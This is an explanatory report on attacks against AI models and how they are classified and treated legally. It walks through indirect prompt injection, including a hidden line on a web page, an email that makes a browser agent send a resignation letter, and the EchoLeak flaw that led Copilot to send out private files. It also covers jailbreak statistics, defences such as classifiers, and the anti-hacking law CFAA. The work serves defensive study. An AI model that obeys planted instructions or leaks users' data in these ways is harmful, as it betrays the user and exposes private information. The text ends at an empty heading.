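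The resulting suffix often looks like gibberish, so a filter can detect it fairly easily. Some newer automated attackers are language models that write readable text. OpenAI uses one, GPT-Red, against its own models. OpenAI also tests them against attackers that adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns.

People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared supposedly forbidden answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company examined them and said that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but a model can break its developer's rules without giving anyone a dangerous new ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the severity of jailbreaks as well as the model's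 resistance to them, and treats cyberattacks separately from chemical and biological harm.

### How a web page gives orders to an assistant

In an indirect prompt injection, the user makes an ordinary request. Suppose Maya asks her browser's assistant to summarise a web page about growing turnips. The page's author has added a line, in type too small for most readers to notice, asking any AI assistant to end its summary with a joke.

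1. The assistant's software fetches the page and copies its text, including the tiny line, into the prompt alongside Maya's request.
2. The model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. The tiny line has the form of an instruction, and training has given the model a strong tendency to follow instructions.
3. If that tendency outweighs the model's training to ignore commands in documents, the summary ends with a joke about turnips.
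4. Maya reads the joke and has no idea where it came from.

Whoever wrote the page has no account with the assistant's maker and has never been in contact with Maya. A joke does her no harm, but the same mechanism can do much more if the assistant is an agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the agent. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

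An attacker can steal information through a prompt injection only if the assistant has what the software developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that outsiders can write, and a way to send data out. If Maya's assistant can also read her email and contact other websites, the line on the turnip page could be an instruction to find a private message and send its contents to the page's author. Without access to her email, the assistant would have nothing private to send. Without a way to contact other websites, it could still put something misleading in the summary, but it couldn't send her message to the author. If it never processed anything written by outsiders, the author couldn't give it instructions.

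The third ability is easy to give an assistant by accident. When an assistant opens a web address, the site's owner can see the address requested, which may contain private text. Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot sent data out through a link, and EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, also combined all three abilities. Removing one of the three prevents this kind of theft but not every kind of harm, since the resignation letter did harm without revealing any secrets.

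### How often the attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate set policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The table gives the success rates for direct and indirect prompt injection.

| Violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
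| Pursuing conflicting objectives | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These percentages must come from a different count than the totals, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%, lower than any figure in the table. The difference between the columns is more informative. Planted instructions worked nearly five times as often as typed ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. This may be because developers had trained these models mainly to be wary of users' requests and had paid less attention to instructions in the documents an agent reads.

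The same work found that ten tries with a selected set of attacks from the contest brought the success rate close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the contest, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026), focused on indirect injection. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

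Gray Swan, the security company behind the later contest, counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user, so the two contests don't show that agents became nine times safer in a year. If an agent had sent off a private file and then mentioned it in its summary, the attack would have counted as a failure. The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available model, but on none of the closed models, so at least some injections don't transfer between models.

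A defence can look strong if its designers test it only on existing attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and looks for a way round it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The study included another contest, with ten models and five defences, in which people wrote injections for an agent to encounter during simulated tasks. First prize was $8,000, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. An attack counted only if the agent could still finish both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter test than the one for the automated attacks.

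Google DeepMind found much the same with its own model, Gemini 2.0. When its researchers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, the attacks succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

The success of prompt injections also depends heavily on the agent's environment. VentureBeat compares results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

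If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in ten tries about 86% of the time, and almost certainly in 200. The actual success rate was still below 80% after 200 tries, so some combinations of task and attack probably fail nearly every time, while others succeed quickly. An average rate can therefore be misleading about any particular agent, which may spend all day on a task that is easy to attack.

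### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model on attacks, as they do with image classifiers. For the agent in Atlas, OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to earn rewards for successful attacks. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker revises the injection several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. Because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, OpenAI hopes to find most attacks before they do. The automated attacker has found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps.

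Google DeepMind (2025) constantly attacks its own Gemini models to find weaknesses and trains them to resist, but accepts that no model is completely immune. This takes a lot of computing power, and it has to continue because attackers keep changing their methods. Training a model to be more cautious could also make it refuse more harmless requests, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

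Classifiers that screen prompts and answers are quicker to change than the model itself. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic brought the model back in July 2026 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. This is impressive for one known technique, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

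Some users thought the returned model had become less capable. In a blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) explains that the model was the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic released the next version under two names, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions. The two have identical parameters, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its safeguards against cyberattacks interfered with unrelated work. As paddo also points out, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests happened on the fallback model. Passing a suspicious request to a weaker model may limit the harm, but that model may also be easier to fool.

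Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the classifiers still block some harmless uses. False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it could catch. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

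The third kind of defence limits what the agent can do if an injection succeeds. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers, which closes one route for stolen data, and asks the user to confirm certain actions. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts when it doesn't need them, and to give it specific tasks rather than telling it to go through their email and do whatever is necessary.

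Confirmation requests work only if people read them, and frequent requests make an agent less useful. Their benefit also varies by model. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, both with and without a policy on when to ask for approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra it cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks didn't fall. These tests covered an agent's own mistakes more than deliberate injections, so they are only a rough guide to how well confirmation would stop an attacker.

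A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first plans the task from the user's request and can use tools, but never receives the text of the web page. The second reads the page but has no tools, and can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software checks the form of the answer and passes it on. An instruction hidden in the page might still make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't make the first model send an email, because the first model never receives the instruction.

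This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, but it makes the agent less flexible. The agent can find the date of a meeting and put it in a calendar, but it can't read a colleague's message and carry out the reasonable requests in it, which is much of what people want an assistant to do.

### Will anyone solve prompt injection?

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company said the nature of the problem makes it hard to offer a firm guarantee, but it still expected to reduce the risk a great deal by finding attacks early and training against them.

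Later results fit both parts of that forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its automated tests, up from 96.23%, so the share that got through fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. Astra scored 99.99% on direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

Astra did less well in an outside test by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks existed before the test, and an attacker who adapted them to Astra might succeed more often. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

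Resistance to jailbreaks has also improved, though the comparison with older models exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyberattack jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company's attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so we should expect those models to score low. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It ran the tests without the public product's classifiers, which should stop some of the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse.

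An attack that rarely works can still affect many agents if it is sent widely enough. If someone sent a malicious email to a million people whose agents read their inboxes, and it worked 0.21% of the time, about 2,100 agents would follow the attacker's instructions.

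## Do security bodies count these attacks as vulnerabilities?

Security bodies list evasion attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections among the attacks on AI systems. They are less consistent about whether a successful attack of this kind shows that the system has a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can use to violate its security policy. The usual way to handle a vulnerability is to identify the flaw, give it a number and issue a fix, but developers can often only make adversarial inputs less likely to work.

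### Lists of attacks, risks and weaknesses

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to give engineers a common vocabulary. It separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and then sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. An evasion attack on a classifier is an integrity violation. An indirect prompt injection can violate availability, integrity or privacy. A user who types in an attack may want private information, control of an agent's tools, or only forbidden output. Jailbreaks fall under this last aim, which is called misuse enablement. Vassilev and colleagues don't divide misuse by subject, because the same techniques often defeat many kinds of restrictions.

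The inclusion of an attack in the taxonomy doesn't show that a product is defective. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, since that depends on the application. They also state that the document creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. A lawyer could cite it to show that engineers call a jailbreak an attack, but not to show that it is a crime.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues the techniques attackers use. Its *ATLAS* (2026) groups them under 16 tactics, or aims, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. Fourteen of these correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional intrusions. The other two, which are specific to AI, are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a surrogate model. *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders,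 counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release.

ATLAS uses "access" broadly, for anything from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where a sensor collects data. Someone who can put stickers on a stop sign therefore has a kind of access to the model in a passing car, though a court might not use the word that way.

ATLAS also catalogues techniques rather than flaws. In its entry on unsafe AI files, MITRE notes that an attacker may not need to exploit a software vulnerability, because a malicious file can use the software's intended features. The entry on evading a model covers crafted inputs as well as deepfakes that get past a biometric check. MITRE labels this technique "Realized", its term for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

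The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks risks for developers who build products on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the 2026 list, for the third year in a row. Disclosure of sensitive information came second, and "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving an agent more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, so that a manipulated or mistaken answer can do damage.

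OWASP (2026) based its top-ten ranking on input from hundreds of experts and research into thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection wouldn't have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used the technique or victims rarely noticed it. The ranking is good evidence that practitioners worry about prompt injection, but much weaker evidence of how often it does harm.

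Some entries on the list don't require an attacker. Misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh, includes a model's false answers to innocent questions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other categories, which range from poisoned training data to an application's careless handling of a model's output.

OWASP's vocabulary has also varied. *LLM01*, an earlier entry on prompt injection, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. OWASP's *Threats through use* separates both from evasion attacks on classifiers, but acknowledges that all three use crafted input to fool a model.

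MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general kinds of mistake in software and hardware. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems that don't properly detect or handle inputs altered to make the systems recognise the wrong thing. A sign reader that mistakes a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign closely fits this description. CWE-1427, a newer entry, covers applications that build prompts from outside text so that the model can't distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. Engineers can therefore describe both problems as weaknesses in a product, whether or not the attacker broke into anything.

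### The email filter that revealed its scores

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is a harder test, because each entry concerns a particular flaw in particular products. A CVE number lets a software company, its customers and the people who found the flaw confirm that they are discussing the same one. Many companies assign numbers for their own products, and MITRE assigns some of the others.

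CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, the filter gave each word in an email a score based on several variables. If the email's total was too low, the filter labelled it spam. The filter also put scores in the email's headers, the lines of technical information that most people never look at.

Researchers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter's model. They then studied the copy to learn what gave an email a good score, and wrote malicious emails that the real filter failed to detect. Other researchers have used this surrogate method against road sign readers, but in this case the training data came from the target itself. The email filter researchers presented their work at the security conference DerbyCon in 2019.

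*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers the whole attack, from collecting the scores to crafting the emails. MITRE's record in the CVE catalogue, *CVE-2019-20634*, shows that MITRE, not Proofpoint, assigned the number.

The filter disclosed information that helped an attacker, and it let through emails it should have stopped. The severity rating reflects only the disclosure. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists a low score of 3.7 out of 10, with a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. Under NIST's taxonomy, however, the evasion is an integrity violation. The rating doesn't count it as one because the severity system uses the older meaning of integrity, and the researchers hadn't changed any data inside the filter.

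The assigned weakness doesn't describe the evasion very well either. Exploit Intel lists it as CWE-697, a general category for incorrect comparisons, rather than CWE-1039.

The most direct fix would be to stop putting the scores in the headers, which would make it much harder for an attacker to train an accurate copy. But the filter would still score emails by their words, and an attacker who learned some other way which words help an email get through could still use them. The evasion probably wouldn't have received a number without the leaked scores. Every spam filter lets some spam through, and spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters long before this.

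### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) fits the catalogue much better. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions about a user's work by searching their emails and documents and adding relevant passages to the model's prompt. With this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, an email from a stranger can end up in the same prompt as confidential files.

The attacker sent the victim one email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it send private material from the prompt to the attacker. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click on anything. Rehberger's earlier attack on Copilot required the recipient to click a link.

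Reddy and Gujral stress in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past several defences in turn, including a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections and a safeguard that removed links from Copilot's answers. The attacker did not need to log in.

Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft assigned the CVE number. Microsoft described the flaw in its advisory as "AI command injection". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

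Someone who is only allowed to email a person must not be able to read that person's files. Any office would recognise this rule, and people can see that EchoLeak broke it without understanding language models.

Customers didn't have to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers. The CVE record that GCVE reproduces has only a dash where the affected version number would normally be. The patch closed one way for data to leave, but it couldn't give the model a dependable way to tell instructions from other text, so it gives customers little assurance about later attacks. Microsoft had fixed Rehberger's earlier flaw in July 2024, and about six months later Aim Labs reported this one in the same product.

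### Why SQL injection can be fixed

Microsoft's phrase "command injection" comes from an older group of attacks, the best known of which is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for an author. A careless programmer might write code that takes the first part of a database command, adds whatever the visitor typed, and sends the result to the database as a single piece of text.

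This works as long as visitors type names. But some characters have a special meaning in SQL, such as marking where a piece of data ends. A visitor who types them in the right places can make the database treat the rest of the input as part of the command. The database might then return every member's borrowing records, or delete them.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before filling the blank. The visitor's text is sent separately as data, so it cannot change the structure of the command. If a visitor types a database command into the search box, the database searches for an author with that name.

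This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so new wording doesn't weaken it. But programmers have to use it, and SQL injection is still common even though the flaw is fully understood and easy to fix in any one program. The security company Malwarebytes (2025) dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and notes that such attacks still occurred 27 years later.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection because the two have a similar cause, but the comparison can wrongly suggest that they also have a similar fix.

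### The confused deputy

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* points out that common defences against prompt injection, such as training a model to prioritise instructions and marking which parts of a prompt are data, impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

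The NCSC prefers to regard the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger might leave a note, apparently from a tenant, asking a caretaker who has keys to every flat in a building to put the tenant's laptop outside the front door. If the caretaker does so, the stranger can take the laptop without entering the building, and the caretaker will have unlocked every door with the correct key.

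In EchoLeak, Copilot was in the caretaker's position. It had permission to read the user's files, and the sender of the email, who did not, used the email to make Copilot read them for the sender's benefit.

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who it is acting for. The NCSC calls a language model "inherently confusable" because no such check inside the model is fully reliable. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

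Developers therefore have more reason to limit the damage a successful injection can cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC also advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions.

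Limits of this kind reduce what an agent can do. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a proposed solution that its author conceded would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The NCSC's argument applies to the model, not to everything built around it. For instance, the design that divides an agent's work between two models restores some of the separation that parameterised queries provide.

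The confused deputy idea fits indirect prompt injection better than it fits the other attacks. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a forbidden answer isn't using anyone else's access to files or accounts. The idea fits the altered stop sign even less well, because nobody has asked the car to do anything.

### What companies pay people to report

Many companies run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The rules on which flaws qualify show what a company is prepared to treat as a security problem. Companies have often left jailbreaks out of their ordinary schemes. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded them, arguing that problems with a model's safety training are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

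Google took a similar approach in the AI bounty it announced in October 2025. It directed people to report jailbreaks through its products' feedback tools but offered to pay for attacks that made a product act against its user. One example was an indirect prompt injection that caused Google Home to unlock a door. Anthropic, by contrast, ran special bounties in 2024 and 2025 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's restrictions across many forbidden subjects. Companies often revise these terms, so a tester can't rely on old ones.

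A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty may still consider them harmful. A bounty works best when a report leads to a repair, and blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave thousands of others that work. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using bounties to measure how well a model resists attack. They warn that such tests can miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find.

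### Does a vulnerability need a broken policy?

On a strict view, a system has a vulnerability only if an attacker can violate a defined policy, such as that outsiders can't read a customer's files or that only staff can open a door. The main argument for this view is that every model makes mistakes, and if every wrong answer an attacker could seek out were a vulnerability, each might need its own CVE number. The catalogue would soon be useless to anyone deciding what to repair.

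On a looser view, a system has a vulnerability if it misbehaves when someone attacks it. NIST's definition of an integrity violation supports this view, since it refers to a system's intended objectives and not to any policy. Supporters can also object that the strict view rewards vagueness. A carmaker that never says how its cars should handle altered signs could claim that no sticker violates its policy, though the passengers would be in just as much danger.

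Every attack in the table passes the looser test, but the strict test gives more varied results.

| Attack | Does it violate a defined policy? |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes. An outsider could obtain files that only the user and their colleagues were allowed to read. |
| Direct prompt injection that reveals a system prompt | Yes, if the operator had decided to keep the system prompt secret. |
| Evasion of the Proofpoint filter | Arguably. The leaked scores are the clearer violation, because no filter can promise to stop every malicious email. |
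| Jailbreak | Only if the developer's limits on what the model may produce count as a security policy. |
| Face recognition attack at a locked gate | Yes, if it lets in someone whom the gate should keep out. |
| Make-up that defeats a street camera | Probably not. Passers-by have usually not agreed to be recognisable. |
| Altered stop sign | Probably not, unless the carmaker has set a requirement for altered signs. |

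The two face recognition attacks may use the same technique and even the same model. A wrong answer at the gate breaks a rule about access because the model's answer decides who gets in, while the answer on the street may only go into a record.

The strict test seems better for the CVE catalogue, whose users need to know what to repair and when they have repaired it. The looser test is better for designing and testing a product, when engineers should want to know about every way of fooling it. A company can change whether an attack counts under the strict test by changing what it specifies its product must do. If a carmaker specified that its cars must still recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, a sticker that fooled the sign reader would expose a vulnerability by either test.

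## Is fooling a camera hacking under US law?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, covers people who get into a computer without permission and people who damage one by sending something to it, whether or not they get in. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car's camera hasn't gotten into the car's computer, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue that the sign sent something to the car and that the car's misreading was damage.

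### What the Act forbids

The Act is in the U.S. Code under the heading *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Four of its provisions matter most for adversarial inputs.

| Provision | What the accused must have done | Access needed? | Damage needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and so obtained information from a protected computer | Yes | No |
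| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally caused damage without authorisation to a protected computer | No | Yes, intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and so recklessly caused damage | Yes | Yes, at least reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and so caused damage and loss | Yes | Yes, as well as loss |

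A protected computer is, broadly, one that affects commerce or communication between US states or with other countries. That includes at least every computer that connects to the internet.

Damage means any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Loss means a victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of assessing the damage and restoring data, along with revenue lost because service was interrupted.

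Victims can also sue. Most must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, but the Act lists alternatives, including physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. In a prosecution under (a)(5)(A), the same harms can turn a misdemeanour into a felony. Calo and colleagues note that sentences can reach 20 years for repeated offences or ones that threaten death or injury.

### Gates up or down

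The leading case on access is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a number plate in a law enforcement database for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

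Six of the nine justices sided with Van Buren. Justice Barrett wrote that access, in computing, means entering a computer or a part of one. Suppose an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X. Using a work computer to take a file from Folder X breaks the Act, but taking one from Folder Y doesn't, even for a forbidden purpose such as applying for a job with a competitor. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", because a person either can or can't enter the system, or the relevant part of it. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work she cited, told the ABA Journal that a violation requires bypassing a gate that is down (*Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*).

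The three dissenting justices thought that permission to use another person's property normally depends on the circumstances. Barrett replied that the government's similar reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer. The majority left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can block access for the purposes of the law, or whether a contract or written policy is enough.

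Barrett also wrote that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. Judges have since disagreed about what that means for victims. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen* (2026), an executive at the pest control company Aptive paid a man $2,000 to join its rival Moxie and hand over his login. The executive used the login to copy Moxie's sales records. Moxie said it had spent more than $5,000 investigating, but the investigation found no harm to its data or systems, so the trial court dismissed the claim.

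The Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, reinstated the claim in January 2026. It held that loss includes the reasonable cost of finding out who broke in and how, but not the cost of investigating what a competitor did with the information. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, covers the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, had taken a narrower view of loss in 2022.

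A carmaker could easily spend $5,000 finding out why its cars had ignored a stop sign. Under *Moxie*, that money might count as loss, but the carmaker would still have to prove that someone had broken the Act. Aptive didn't dispute that the Act had been broken, because its executive had plainly used another person's password. A carmaker that relied on (a)(5)(A) would have to show damage as well as loss.

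### Radio signals, phone calls and a poker machine

Courts have applied the Act to some unusual kinds of interference. The broadest reading is the Seventh Circuit's in *United States v. Mitra* (2005). Madison, Wisconsin, had an emergency radio system in which a computer assigned conversations to free channels. On Halloween 2003, when the city had at least 50,000 visitors, Rajib Mitra broadcast a powerful signal that kept the computer from receiving the data it needed, so police and other emergency services could not coordinate. In November he sent signals that added sounds, such as a woman's sexual moan, to the ends of official conversations.

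The court upheld Mitra's conviction under (a)(5). It accepted that his signals were information and that the radio system counted as a computer because it contained a chip that processed them. The Halloween signal had impaired the system's availability, and the sounds had impaired the integrity of official communications. Mitra objected that this reading would extend the Act to every mobile phone and iPod. Judge Easterbrook replied that Congress had chosen general words, so "the effective scope of the statute grows" as more devices acquire built-in intelligence.

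Easterbrook relied on the Act's other requirements to protect innocent people. A driver who runs into the back of a car and sets off its computerised airbag commits no offence under the Act, he wrote, because the damage must be intentional. This example would help a prosecutor in a stop sign case, because the car's sensor detects a physical event and Easterbrook didn't suggest that the driver was innocent for lack of a transmission. But the example was only an aside. Mitra had conceded that he was guilty if the Act's words had their ordinary meaning, so the court did not have to decide what else might count as a transmission.

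*Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* concerned a flood of ordinary messages. According to Balasubramani's *Sixth Circuit* (2011), after a builder fired a union member, the union allegedly hired an auto-dialling service and urged its members to send the company thousands of calls and emails. Justia's *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' Int'l Union* (2011) records that the messages clogged the company's systems.

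According to *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers’ Int’l Union of N. Am* in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the Sixth Circuit allowed the builder to pursue its claim about transmissions but not its claim about access. Anyone was free to phone or email the company, so the callers had not accessed its systems without authorisation. They could still have caused damage, which in the court's view includes reducing someone's ability to use their data or system, even if no files are altered.

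The third case, *United States v. Kane*, had the opposite outcome. Two gamblers found a bug in certain video poker machines that let them make a machine pay a winning hand again at a higher stake by switching games, inserting money and cashing out in a particular order. They won hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the government charged them with exceeding their authorised access.

Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013) reports that a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charge against the video poker gamblers. They had permission to play, they hadn't agreed to any terms of use, and the machine's software set the limits of play. The government later dropped the charge. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside the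 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2012), criticised the government's theory because it would turn a law about unauthorised access into one about any fraud that involves a computer.

*Kane* is weak authority, since no appeals court reviewed the recommendation. Accounts also conflict on whether the poker machine was a protected computer. Proskauer reports that the magistrate did not regard it as one, while Calo and colleagues, citing a 2015 order, write that the court did. The disagreement matters little for a modern car, which normally has an internet connection. A bigger limitation is that the charge required access, so the case does not settle how (a)(5)(A) applies.

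### Five invented cases

Calo and colleagues used decisions like these to apply the Act to five hypothetical cases, including the founder who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. They assumed that attacks that work in the laboratory would also work in the real world.

| Invented case | Why the Act might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| An abusive man buys a local television advert containing a sound that means nothing to people but makes his ex-partner's voice assistant publish her location | The sound transmits a command to her device | The device accepts voice commands, and the harm is to her rather than to the device |
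| The founder defaces stop signs, a competitor's car misses one, and a person is injured | The sign transmits false information to the car and endangers the public | Changing what a car passes on the street is not much like sending it code |
| A shoplifter wears make-up that causes a shop's face recognition system to identify her as somebody else | Her face misleads the system as the sign misleads the car | She has changed only her own appearance |
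| Teenagers send a lender thousands of skateboarding pictures labelled as low-risk behaviour, and one of them, a keen skateboarder, gets a loan and defaults | They have planted a hidden flaw in the lender's model | The lender invited the public to submit and rate examples |
| An employee in the United States queries a drug-dosing model in a way that reconstructs the European data used to train it | The drug company never meant to release the data | The employee had permission to query the model |

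The loan case is an example of poisoning, but it raises the question of whether someone can hack a system by using an open channel in a way its owner didn't expect.

In 2018 Calo and colleagues considered the answer unclear in all five cases. In a December 2020 interview, Calo said more firmly that the Act "technically does not reach" adversarial machine learning. The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* six months later.

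That decision made the dosing case much harder to prosecute, because the employee, like Van Buren, misused a system he was allowed to use. A prosecutor could argue that the training data was off limits, like Folder X, but the employee never opened a folder. He inferred the data from the model's answers. The decision also weakened an argument that had troubled Calo and colleagues, that breaking a website's terms of service could amount to hacking. But the justices left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits.

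For the television advert, the stop sign and the make-up, *Van Buren* mostly rules out charges under the provisions that require access. A prosecutor's best argument is under (a)(5)(A), which the Court did not interpret in that case.

### The altered stop sign

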